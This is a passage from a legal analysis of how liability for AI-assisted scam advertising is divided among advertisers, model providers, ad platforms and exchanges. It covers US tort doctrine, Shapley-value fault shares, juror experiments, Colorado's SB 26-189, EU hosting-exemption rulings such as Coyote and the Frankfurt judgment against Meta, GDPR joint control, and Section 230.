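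American courts have faced this problem in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before reaching the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the railway to be held liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, now treats each of several acts as a cause if each alone would have been enough to cause the harm. The NESS test that Braham and van Hees use leads to the same result.

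In other cases only one defendant caused the harm, but nobody knows which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from, and a 50% chance was not enough to prove a case against either man. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the full damages.

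*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many more possible culprits. Judith Sindell developed a tumor that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify the one that had made her mother's pills. The same court thought applying the *Summers* rule would be unfair, because the company responsible might not be among the defendants. It let her sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company that could not show it hadn't made the pills would pay a share of the judgment equal to its share of the market. Over many such cases, a company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

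These rules could help with parts of an advertising chain. *Summers* fits a case where two careless advertisers ran similar false ads and the investor cannot remember which one persuaded them. *Sindell* might fit if any of several language models could have produced the false claim about a regulator's approval. But DES was much the same whoever made it, while language models can differ in how often they invent claims. Suppose one model writes 60% of investment ads and invents an approval in one ad per thousand, while another writes 40% and does so in three per thousand. The second model is then twice as likely to be the source, despite its smaller market share. Many American courts have rejected market-share liability, and those that accept it have mostly confined it to nearly identical products.

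Neither rule was designed for systems that interact. In both cases the court was uncertain which defendant had done the harm, whereas the difficulty with emergent harm is that the systems caused it together. The decision in *Summers* to make careless defendants produce the evidence does carry over, partly because they are usually better placed to do so. Custers and colleagues' proposal to presume every party liable would go further, because the victim would not have to prove carelessness first.

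### When the causes need each other

An invented campaign shows what happens to the but-for test when systems interact. The amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| What is present | Investors' losses |
|---|---|
| No deceptive text | 0 |
| Deceptive text alone | 10 |
| Text and the platform's targeting | 70 |
| Text and the exchange's wider reach | 30 |
| Text, targeting and wider reach | 100 |

The targeting and the exchange's wider reach do no harm without the deceptive text. Removing the text would save the investors 100, removing the targeting would save 70, and removing the wider reach would save 30. All three are therefore but-for causes, but the test makes the three parties responsible for a total of 200, twice the actual loss. In the example of the two news sites, the same test made nobody a cause.

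The total is too high because most of the loss requires more than one cause, and the test assigns the whole shared part to each cause. The text alone causes 10 of the 100 in harm. Combining it with the targeting adds 60, combining it with the exchange adds 20, and combining all three adds another 10. So 90 of the 100 is emergent harm.

Suppose the 100 represents 100 investors who lost $1,000 each and sue separately. Of these, 70 would not have invested without the targeting, but nobody can tell which 70. In a civil case, an investor normally has to show that something was more likely than not a cause. If a court accepted the 70% figure as proof, every investor could win against the platform, which would pay for all 100 losses although its targeting caused only 70. None would win against the exchange, because there is only a 30% chance that it made the difference for any given investor. Courts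 are often reluctant to decide cases on statistics alone, but without them an investor may be unable to prove a case against either company. One lawsuit on behalf of all the investors would largely avoid this problem, because the court could look at the total.

In a negligence case, the investor must also show that the company was careless and that the harm was of a foreseeable kind. Yao accepts that treating AI failures as foreseeable in general helps establish that a company had some duty of care, but points out that this doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties.

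### Fixing the shares

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing joint gains that also works for joint losses. The method adds the three causes one at a time and charges each with the loss it adds. That charge depends on the order, so each cause's final share is its average charge over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Added by text | Added by targeting | Added by exchange |
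|---|---|---|---|
| Text, targeting, exchange | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Text, exchange, targeting | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Targeting, text, exchange | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Targeting, exchange, text | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange, text, targeting | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Exchange, targeting, text | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **53.3** | **33.3** | **13.3** |

The averages add up to 100, apart from rounding. Dividing each part of the loss equally among the causes required to produce it gives the same shares. The text's share is all of the first 10, half of the 60, half of the 20 and a third of the last 10.

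Averaging across the possible orders keeps a company's share from depending on its position in the chain. Using only the true order, in which the advertiser wrote the text before the platform targeted it, would charge the advertiser 10, the platform 60 and the exchange 30. The advertiser would then pay the least, even though it wrote the deceptive text.

One problem with this method is that the shares depend on how many parties the court counts. So far the advertiser has been the only party answering for the text. Suppose the court also counts the model provider, because the text needed both of them. The advertiser and the provider would each owe 34.2, the platform 22.5 and the exchange 9.2. The platform's share would fall by about a third, although it did nothing differently. A company could also try to raise or lower its partners' shares by arguing about whether two firms should count as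 one.

Shapley shares also measure cause without accounting for fault. If the exchange took reasonable care, it would owe nothing in negligence. The same method would then take the exchange's wider reach as given and assign 65 to the advertiser and 35 to the platform. An honest advertiser that relied on the model might deserve a smaller share than one that lied on purpose, even though the words and the losses were the same.

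The method also needs figures for campaigns that never ran, such as what investors would have lost without targeting. The platform can best supply them, because it can show the same ad with and without a feature and compare the results. The delivery audits by Imana and colleagues did something similar from outside the platform, but they measured who saw the ads. Measuring how much money people later lost would take much longer.

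American juries usually assign each party a percentage of fault by judgment rather than calculation. A jury might give a deliberate liar 80%, for example. Shapley shares could still be useful as a starting point or as a check on whether a proposed division makes sense.

### Collecting when the advertiser has gone

Suppose the jury adopts the Shapley shares as its percentages of fault, and the advertiser has no money. The amount the investors recover then depends on who bears the advertiser's share of 53.3.

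Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. The platform pays 33.3 and the exchange 13.3, so the investors recover 46.7 and bear the advertiser's share themselves. Under joint and several liability, the investors can collect the full 100 from either company. That company may then seek contributions from the others, though it may not recover their full shares.

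Many US states have adopted compromises. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a defendant is liable for all the damages only if its share of the fault reaches 51%. This rule doesn't help the investors here, who still recover 46.7, because the only party above the threshold is the advertiser, which cannot pay.

Another compromise divides an unpaid share among the remaining parties in proportion to their own shares. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which a California court raised two solvent defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

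| Rule | The platform owes at most | The exchange owes at most | Investors recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 33.3 | 13.3 | 46.7 |
| Joint liability only at 51% fault or more | 33.3 | 13.3 | 46.7 |
| Unpaid share divided proportionally | 71.4 | 28.6 | 100 |
| Full joint and several liability | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The exchange could object that the last rule might make it pay for everything because it was the company with money, even though it was only 13.3% at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give a more extreme example. A victim loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, one defendant is 1% at fault, and another is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the defendant who was 1% at fault.

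The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the advertiser's share, and the investors were not at fault. The exchange failed to take reasonable care, or it would owe nothing. It can also manage the risk better, since it can refuse an advertiser that looks likely to disappear, ask for a deposit, or buy insurance. An investor who has never heard of the advertiser can do none of these things.

This reply is a convincing argument for protecting the investors, but a less convincing one for making the exchange pay the whole amount, because the platform was more at fault and could also pay. Dividing the unpaid share proportionally protects the investors just as well while both companies are solvent, and limits the exchange's payment to 28.6. If the platform also goes bankrupt, the exchange again has to pay the whole amount. A company in that position would have a reason to leave the business, as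 Cooter and Porat warned.

The exchange could raise a further objection. Joint and several liability applies to a loss that a court cannot divide by cause, and without the exchange the investors would still have lost 70. The *Restatement* would have the court divide by cause first where it can. On that view, the exchange is jointly liable only for the 30 it helped to cause, and the platform only for 70. Those amounts overlap by 10, the part that required all three causes, so together the two companies would owe 90. The investors would lose the remaining 10, which the text would have cost them with no help from either company. This seems the most accurate result, but it requires the detailed figures in the example. A court without them would probably treat the loss as indivisible. (European law on defective products also uses joint and several liability.)

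The victims' own conduct can reduce the award too. If the jury finds an investor 10% at fault for ignoring the fund's documents, comparative negligence reduces the award by 10%. In the few states that keep the older rule of contributory negligence, any fault by the investor can defeat a negligence claim. Some states reduce the award for partial fault but bar recovery once the victim's share reaches a limit, such as 50%.

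### Where jurors put the AI's share

All these rules depend on percentages that jurors may find hard to assign when an AI system seems to have done the damage. Nguyen and colleagues studied this in an online experiment with 199 Americans who acted as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

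At first, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI system in at least one case. When it was no longer an option, its share often went to someone other than the company behind it. Three participants began with the same figures for the manuscript case and ended up in very different places:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
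| First participant, afterward | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, afterward | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, afterward | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion, and the third moved blame toward the victim and the user. Under comparative negligence, the third participant's change would reduce the victim's award for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

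Suppose the company should absorb all of the AI's fault. By that standard, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) shifted some of its fault to others. But this count includes the second participant, who may only have been making the numbers add up to 100. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or the user received more blame than a proportional increase would have given them. The 27% figure is better evidence that removing the AI works against victims and users, but even it may be somewhat too high. People can change their minds for other reasons, and no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still included.

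In the investment example, the "user" of the language model is the advertiser. If jurors moved the model's share of the blame to the advertiser, the investors would have a larger claim against the party least likely to pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability for negligence, already make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. Their proposal would not help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

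Under such a rule, jurors might bend the facts to make a rich company pay. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues explained a liability rule to the participants and let them divide the fault a third time, with a calculator showing who would owe what. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who could collect, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only rules without thresholds. After adjusting for participants' starting points, the researchers found a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favor (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

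A few of the crossings do look strategic. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, where it would owe all the damages, and justified this by assuming the company had given assurances about data safety, which the case did not mention.

This is fairly good evidence that people don't routinely adjust the facts to suit the rule. But the participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear lawyers argue and then deliberate together. None of the cases involved an advertising platform or an exchange, so it is unclear how jurors would divide fault among several companies that each ran their own system.

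### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer of an automated decision system, according to their relative fault, when someone sues over a decision under the state's discrimination laws. The law covers systems that materially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Approved in May 2026, it replaces the state's earlier AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

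Suppose a developer sells a program that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to reject people. Under this rule, the developer is liable only if the employer used the program in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to, and the program materially influenced the decision. If the employer bought a program for scheduling interviews and used it to choose whom to hire, the developer would not be liable. The employer remains liable for its own conduct in both cases.

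Cobbe and colleagues found that large providers can often dictate terms to their customers, but the law also limits what those terms can do. If a developer's standard terms required the employer to cover damages for the developer's own discriminatory conduct, that clause would be void, although either company could still buy insurance.

The legislature's new section does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. It also does not allow courts to assign a share of liability to the person bringing the claim unless existing law already does. This second limit should restrict one way the AI's share of the blame could fall on the victim.

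The law should also make the first step of a claim easier. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask for the name of the system, its version number and its developer, and both companies must keep relevant records for at least three years. But only the state's attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties. The law does not define relative fault or provide a method for measuring it, so courts will have to work that out case by case.

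It would not help the investors in the misleading ad, because the law excludes advertising and marketing from the decisions it covers. That exclusion also appears to include the delivery of job ads, so the new rule covers an employer's program for ranking applicants but probably not a platform's choice of who sees the job ad.

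## European law: platforms that control what is shown

In the European Union, a platform can now lose the hosting exemption by choosing who sees an ad. The exemption shields a service from liability for users' content that it neither knows of nor controls, and it is one of a platform's main defenses when someone sues over content that users or advertisers posted.

### The neutral host

The exemption comes from the e-Commerce Directive, which the EU adopted in 2000, three years before MySpace, the first major social network. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026), in *When Hosting Becomes Doing*, explain that lawmakers then saw the internet mainly as a source of economic growth and worried that online services would not develop if national laws made them vet everything users uploaded.

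Article 14 of the directive covered services that store information at a user's request. These services were not liable for illegal content they did not know about, but they could lose this protection against a damages claim if they were aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A service that learned of illegal content kept its protection if it quickly removed the content or blocked access to it. Article 15 barred governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. The Digital Services Act has since replaced these rules with its own Articles 6 and 8, which are much the same, so rulings on the directive still matter.

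The exemption can only remove liability, so a victim always needs another law that makes the platform liable, such as a law on trademarks, privacy or misleading advertising. A platform that loses the exemption is in the same position as any other company and may still win the case.

In *Google France* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, limited the exemption to neutral services. Louis Vuitton and other companies objected that Google let advertisers buy their trademarks as keywords, so that a search for Louis Vuitton could bring up ads for imitations. The Court held that a service is neutral if its role is "merely technical, automatic and passive", because it then has no knowledge of or control over what it stores. Google ranked the ads partly by what advertisers paid, but the Court did not think charging for ads and setting the terms of payment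 were enough to make Google an active participant, though helping to write an ad or choose its keywords might be.

In 2021, in a case about pirated recordings on YouTube, the Court held that recommending videos to suit a user's tastes did not show that YouTube knew of particular illegal ones. A platform could therefore build a system that selected and promoted content, then argue in its defense that no employee had looked at the result. In the investment example, it could say that no employee had read the six misleading ads its software picked out of three hundred.

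### Control by algorithm

The judgment that weakened this argument involved Coyote System, a French company whose driving app passes on drivers' reports of what is happening on the road, including police checks. French authorities can order such services to stop passing on reports of certain checks, for a limited time and in a limited area, if the reports could interfere with investigations of serious crime (Sousa, 2026, *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability*). Coyote challenged the rule, arguing among other things that it was only a host. The CJEU decided the case on 16 June 2026, together with a dispute over age checks on pornographic websites run by the Czech company WebGroup.

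The Court repeated that a service does not qualify for the exemption merely because it stores users' information. It must also be neutral, which means having neither knowledge of the information nor control over it. The Court then held that these two conditions are independent. According to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), a provider that controls the information loses the exemption even if automation keeps it from learning what the information is.

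An operator can exercise control through an algorithm that fixes in advance the conditions under which information will or will not appear, even if the operator never steps in afterward to promote, change or delete a particular item. The operator has control if its algorithm determines how, under what conditions and in what order people see the content, but not if the algorithm only sorts and indexes content to make it easier to find.

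A service with this kind of control also loses the protection of Article 15, so that article no longer prevents a court or government from requiring it to screen everything it shows.

The Court left the French Council of State to decide whether Coyote had control. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, a law firm's note, describes evidence that Coyote's algorithm combined drivers' reports, filtered out unconfirmed ones, and generated traffic information from the rest. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought this created a new body of information rather than simply relaying the drivers' reports. The Court added that France could impose its ban even if Coyote was a host. The banned reports were specific enough for software to block without anyone at Coyote reading them, so the ban did not amount to general monitoring.

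### Indexing and the operator's own interest

Under the judgment, the operator has control if it determines the order and conditions "in its own interest or that of its service". Dirkzwager's *"Algorithmic control" puts online service providers' liability exemption at risk* quotes this qualification from the ruling. The CJEU's press release, *Information society services* (2026), omits it, which makes the test look broader than it is.

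It is unclear how much the qualification narrows the test. A library catalog that lists books by author ranks them, but only to help readers find them. A feed that puts the most engaging posts first keeps people on the service longer, which brings in more advertising revenue. Many features serve both the user and the service. For example, a search engine that puts the most useful result first also benefits, because satisfied users come back.

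Lawyers read the judgment differently. Conventus Law's *The End of the Hosting Defence as We Know It* warns that a service might now lose the exemption by using any automatic system to recommend or moderate content. De Bandt disagrees that every ranking system has this effect, and looks instead at whether the algorithm determines distribution in the provider's own interest. De Bandt's reading fits the wording better, because the Court would have had little reason to mention indexing and the operator's interest if every algorithm counted as control.

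An advertising auction is one of the easier cases. Ranking ads by total value goes well beyond indexing, and the auction seems to serve the platform's interest, even if users sometimes benefit too.

That conclusion is in some tension with *Google France*, since Google's payment-based ranking of search ads also determined the order in which people saw them. One way to reconcile the two rulings is that payment alone is still not enough, but modern platforms also choose the audience through delivery optimization. Even so, a court applying the 2026 test to the 2010 facts might well decide against Google.

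The ad exchange is harder to classify. It also profits from running an auction, but it mostly passes ads on and may store very little. A news site that shows whatever ads the exchange sends has even less control.

### When a platform knows enough

A month later, in *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, the Court explained what kind of knowledge makes a platform lose the exemption. Italy bans almost all gambling advertising. According to the CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026), a press release on the case, the Italian communications regulator AGCOM fined Google €750,000 in 2022 over YouTube videos that promoted gambling. The videos were on five channels, and AGCOM ordered Google to remove 630 of them.

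Their creator belonged to YouTube's partner program, in which Google shares advertising revenue with channels that meet its conditions. Before accepting a channel, Google examines its main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and details such as titles and descriptions. An Italian court had treated Google as a host and ruled in its favor. AGCOM appealed, and the higher court asked the CJEU whether the exemption applied.

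The CJEU held that it did not. The full text, available in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), shows that the decisive point was that Google examined the channels before sharing revenue with them. This gave Google specific knowledge of their essential content, whether a person or a program did the examining, and even though nobody watched every video. Subject to the Italian court's own findings, Google "could not reasonably have been unaware" that the channels were mainly about gambling.

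The Court did not hold that every form of awareness disqualifies a platform from the exemption. If a user's complaint made a platform lose the exemption entirely, the rule protecting platforms that quickly remove content would be pointless. The table combines this judgment with the earlier ones.

| What the service does | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Sorts and indexes content so that people can find it | Keeps it |
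| Learns of an illegal item by chance or from a complaint | Keeps it if it acts quickly |
| Uses software to detect illegal uploads | Keeps it, if this is all it does |
| Helps an advertiser improve or promote its ads | Loses it for those ads |
| Examines a channel's essential content for a revenue-sharing deal | Loses it for that channel |
| Ranks content in its own interest | Loses it, even if it knows nothing about the content |

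Meta's fraud scores do not clearly fit any row. The Court has tolerated detection software, which suggests that scoring advertisers would not by itself make Meta lose the exemption. But according to Horwitz's reporting, Meta also used the scores to charge suspected scammers more, which is a commercial decision about whose ads to show. A score of 90% might also make Meta aware of facts from which the illegality is apparent. In that case, even a neutral host would have to remove the ad quickly to avoid paying damages.

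### The Frankfurt judgment against Meta

On 16 September 2026, the Frankfurt Regional Court applied the control test to scam ads much like the one in the investment example. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes the decision as one of the first national judgments to apply the exemption to a major social media platform since the *Coyote* ruling.

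Finanzfluss is a German financial education company, and Thomas Kehl is its co-founder and public face. Scammers used the company's name and logo, and Kehl's name and picture, in fake profiles and paid ads on Facebook and Instagram. People who clicked ended up in closed WhatsApp groups that promoted fraudulent investments. In Scheibchen's (2026) interview *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher*, Kehl said one victim had lost about €50,000 and that the scammers now used AI-generated videos and faked chats.

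Finanzfluss reported more than a thousand ads from over 300 accounts. It sent nearly 260 reports in August 2024 alone, and some posts stayed online for up to 62 days (Stan, 2026, *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*). New fakes appeared almost daily, and the company needed a full-time employee to find and report them.

Meta argued that it only supplied technical infrastructure and automated tools, while users were responsible for the content, targeting and placement of ads. On that view, it would have been liable only for ads that it knew about and failed to remove in time. The court rejected this defense. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* that the court held that both the ad auction and the feed algorithms gave Meta control over what users saw. The court contrasted this with a simple chronological feed.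 Penfrat (2026) pointed out in a Mastodon post that the court named Mastodon and Bluesky as services with a better claim to the exemption from liability.

The comparison shows how the test works for ordinary posts, which a service can show in chronological order. An ad has no natural place in that order, so a platform has to choose ads another way. Showing each version of an advertiser's ad equally often would be closer to neutral than giving most of the budget to the version with the most clicks.

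Because losing the exemption does not create liability, the court also needed a law that Meta had broken. As Nicolas (2026) reported in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*, it found that the ads violated the company's and Kehl's rights of personality, which in German law protect a name, an image and a reputation. It then ordered Meta to do the following:

- Stop publishing or distributing other people's content that uses the Finanzfluss name or Kehl's name or image without consent, where it matches the examples in the case or is essentially the same.
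- Disclose how widely each infringing item spread, how often people viewed it and how much Meta earned from it.
- Compensate the company and Kehl for the damage, including damage from further sharing by other people. Kehl is also entitled to money for non-financial harm.
- Pay €3,568.81 in legal fees from before the lawsuit, plus interest.

The court did not set the amount of compensation. It can fine Meta up to €250,000 for each future violation of the ban on distribution. The ban also covers spelling variations such as "finanzfluss499" and "thomas_kehl".

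The court refused to issue broadly worded bans not tied to concrete examples, rejected a copyright claim, and declared one trademark request inadmissible because another already covered it. The company behind Finanzfluss has to pay 10% of the court costs and Meta the rest.

The judgment was not final when these reports appeared in September. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its next steps, and that it already took strong action against scam ads. If Meta appeals, a higher court could read the *Coyote* test more narrowly. In March 2026, before the CJEU's ruling, an appeals court in Warsaw had found, like the Frankfurt court, that Meta takes an active part in advertising.

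The order to disclose views and revenue could be as valuable as the compensation, because it makes Meta supply evidence that victims normally cannot get.

But the compensation will go to the people the scammers impersonated. Someone who lost €50,000 would need a claim of their own, based on a law that protects investors or deceived consumers. Without the exemption, Meta could not answer such a claim by saying that it was only a host, but the investor would still have to prove that the ad led to the loss.

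The case was also unusually clear because, as Kehl told Scheibchen, Finanzfluss never places ads, so any ad that carries its name is fake. A platform can apply that rule without knowing anything about finance, but no such rule would identify the six ads that made a lawful fund sound slightly safer than it was.

### Data law and liability for the whole damage

European data protection law offers another way around the hosting exemption and may apply to the ad exchange. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Two or more organizations that decide this together are joint controllers.

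The CJEU interpreted joint control broadly in *IAB Europe* (2024). IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, had written technical rules for recording whether website visitors agree to the use of their data for targeted ads. Websites store each visitor's choices as a string of characters and send it to the companies that take part in ad auctions. The Court held that the string is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that the association could be a joint controller even if it never saw the data, because it influenced, for its own purposes, how its members handled the string.

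An exchange that sets the rules for what bidders receive about a viewer could be a joint controller for the same reason, even if it knew little about the viewer or the ad. But the Court also held that writing the rules for consent did not automatically make the association responsible for what its members did with the data afterward, such as targeting ads, so each stage must be analyzed separately.

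In December 2025, the Court applied similar reasoning to an advertising site. An ad on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photograph and phone number. Russmedia removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reported that the Court held Russmedia responsible for the personal data in the ad, although the company had not supplied it.

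Removing the ad within an hour would probably have been quick enough for the hosting exemption. But the Court held that a controller cannot use the exemption to avoid its duties under the GDPR. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) explains that the Court treated the site and the anonymous advertiser as joint controllers. Russmedia's terms had allowed it to copy and pass on users' ads for its own commercial purposes, which helped to show that it was not acting only on the advertiser's behalf. The Court also required such sites to check ads for sensitive personal data, such as details of someone's sex life, before publishing them. If they find any, they must confirm that the advertiser is the person described or has a legal basis for using the data, such as that person's explicit consent.

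Joint control matters to victims because of Article 82 of the GDPR. If several controllers are responsible for damage caused by the same use of data, they are jointly and severally liable for the whole amount. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage, so the burden of proof is on the defendants, as in the case of the two hunters.

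The rule could help the investors in the invented campaign, who lost $100,000 but would have lost $70,000 less without the platform's targeting. If the targeting broke data protection law and the platform and the exchange jointly controlled it, the investors might be able to claim the $70,000 from either company, even though the advertiser has disappeared.

They would first have to show that the unlawful use of their data caused the loss. A court might decide that the ad's false promises caused it and that the data only helped the ad reach them. Someone like Kehl would have a more direct claim, since his name and picture are themselves personal data.

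### Objections to the control test

The most practical objection is that a platform can't judge the legality of everything it shows. Using keyword searches alone, Austria's communications regulator, RTR, identified more than 634,000 ads for scams and dubious offers on Meta's platforms in its *Analyse des Betrugsoekosystems auf Meta Plattformen*. About 83,000 of them were for investment fraud. Meta had already removed 62.4% of all the ads identified by the time the data were collected. This suggests that Meta can recognize a large share of such ads, but that many get past its systems or stay up for a while. If Meta is liable for all of them, it has to find ads that nobody has reported and no employee has seen.

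The problem is less serious if the law behind the claim requires fault, because a platform that took reasonable care could still avoid paying damages.

Platforms may also remove too much. A platform may have to pay damages if it leaves up a fake ad, but it usually loses only the fee if it rejects an honest one. It may therefore reject anything doubtful, including a small charity's appeal or a news report that shows a scam to warn people about it. The Frankfurt court reduced this danger by tying its bans to concrete examples. The danger is greater for users' posts than for ads. Delaying an ad for a day to check the advertiser does relatively little harm to public debate, but delaying posts for that long would stop people from discussing the news.

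The Court's reasoning also leaves open whether a platform that loses the exemption must still follow the Digital Services Act's rules on recommending content. The Act applies those rules to online platforms, which it defines as a kind of hosting service. But in *Coyote* the Court held that a service that controls distribution by algorithm does not provide hosting in the sense of Article 14, and the Act defines hosting in nearly the same words. Taken literally, this would let a platform argue that the rules on recommending content do not apply to it because it recommends content. Lawmakers can't have intended this, and courts could avoid it by removing the exemption only for the content a platform controls, while still treating the platform as a host for the purpose of its duties. The European Commission evidently does not think that Meta has escaped those duties, since it announced its preliminary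 finding on scam ads almost six months after the judgment.

Baneke and colleagues see a tension between the demand for neutrality and the duties of very large platforms. The Digital Services Act requires these platforms to look for and reduce serious risks, which is difficult to do passively. Article 7 of the act partly deals with this by protecting platforms that investigate illegal content, whether voluntarily and in good faith or to comply with the law. But it does not specify what happens when a platform changes its ranking to make scams less visible, which also involves deciding what people see. The Court's phrase about the operator's own interest might help such a platform, if courts accept that a change made to protect users does not count against it. The phrase would help much less if the rest of the ranking is still designed to increase revenue.

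The best argument for the control test is that whoever directs distribution is usually in the best position to change it. Imana and colleagues' comparison of Facebook and LinkedIn supports this. Under the older approach, a platform had a stronger defense if its staff knew less about what its software was promoting. The control test removes that advantage for any platform that ranks content for its own benefit.

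This argument supports holding the platform responsible for distribution, but not necessarily for the whole loss. The control test does not divide damages between the platform and the advertiser, so national courts will have to do that under their own rules.

The test also matters only if the content is illegal. In the lawful version of the investment example, the six misleading ads may break the rules on misleading advertising, and the platform could then need the exemption. But if every ad is accurate, there may be no illegal content for the platform to be liable for, even if its software sends the ads mostly to people who can't afford to lose money.

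## United States law: publishing, design and assistance

Under Section 230, a 1996 US statute, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Most US courts regard ranking as part of publishing, so a platform that ranks content in its own interest usually keeps this protection. In the European Union, such a platform can lose the hosting exemption.

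Someone who loses money through a scam ad can try to get around the statute by arguing that the platform helped make the ad, or that the platform's own design caused the harm. If that works, the victim still needs a legal ground for holding the platform liable, such as that it assisted the scammer.

### Publishing other people's content

Congress passed Section 230 because court decisions had made moderation risky. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that services that voluntarily removed some offensive posts had become liable for the ones they left up. A service could avoid this risk by not moderating at all. Section 230 removed the problem for most kinds of claim, with exceptions that include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

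Courts read Section 230 broadly from the start. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted notices on America Online for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and death threats. America Online took down the first notice, but more appeared, and he sued the company for reacting too slowly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 bars claims over a publisher's usual decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content, even after a complaint. The court reasoned that if a complaint could make a service liable, the service would have a reason to remove whatever anyone complained about. In Europe, a host can lose its protection if it ignores a complaint about clearly illegal content.

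Section 230 does not protect a service for content that it helped to make. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so one ad can have two providers. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking for housemates. EPIC, a US privacy group, explains that the site made users state their preferences about matters such as gender, sexual orientation and family status, then used the answers to limit which listings they saw. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had contributed materially to the alleged illegality and so had no protection for that part of its service. Some users also wrote discriminatory remarks in a blank box for further comments, but the court held that the site was protected for those because it had not asked for them.

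Courts disagree about whether platforms are legally responsible for their recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms suggested Hamas content to people likely to be interested in it. The federal appeals court in New York ruled 2–1 for Facebook. It reasoned that publishers have always decided what to show to whom, and that using software to do this well does not make other people's content Facebook's own.

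Another appeals court reached a similar result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people murdered by a white supremacist at a Charleston church in 2015, accused Facebook of radicalizing the killer. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, as the ABA Journal reported. The denial ended her lawsuit but did not settle the question for other courts.

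*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) reached the opposite result. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it to her. The appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated a platform's selection of posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. The appeals court concluded that if a recommendation is TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not cover it, because the statute only protects services from liability for what other people say. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video.

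This argument exposes a tension between two descriptions of ranking, though both can be true. Platforms call ranking their own speech when a government tries to regulate it, and the publication of other people's speech when a victim sues. A newspaper's front page likewise expresses the editor's judgment, although other people wrote the articles. Nearly everything a publisher does involves some choice of its own, so Section 230 would protect very little if it excluded every such choice.

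### When the platform helps to write the ad

Victims of scam ads have sued Meta several times in California, testing these rules. In the Ninth Circuit case *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), two users alleged that Meta had sought ad sales in China even though an internal study found that nearly 30% of ads from advertisers there violated one of its policies. According to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Suit Over Scam Ads*, the court considered soliciting and assisting advertisers "neutral" activities that did not amount to developing fraudulent content.

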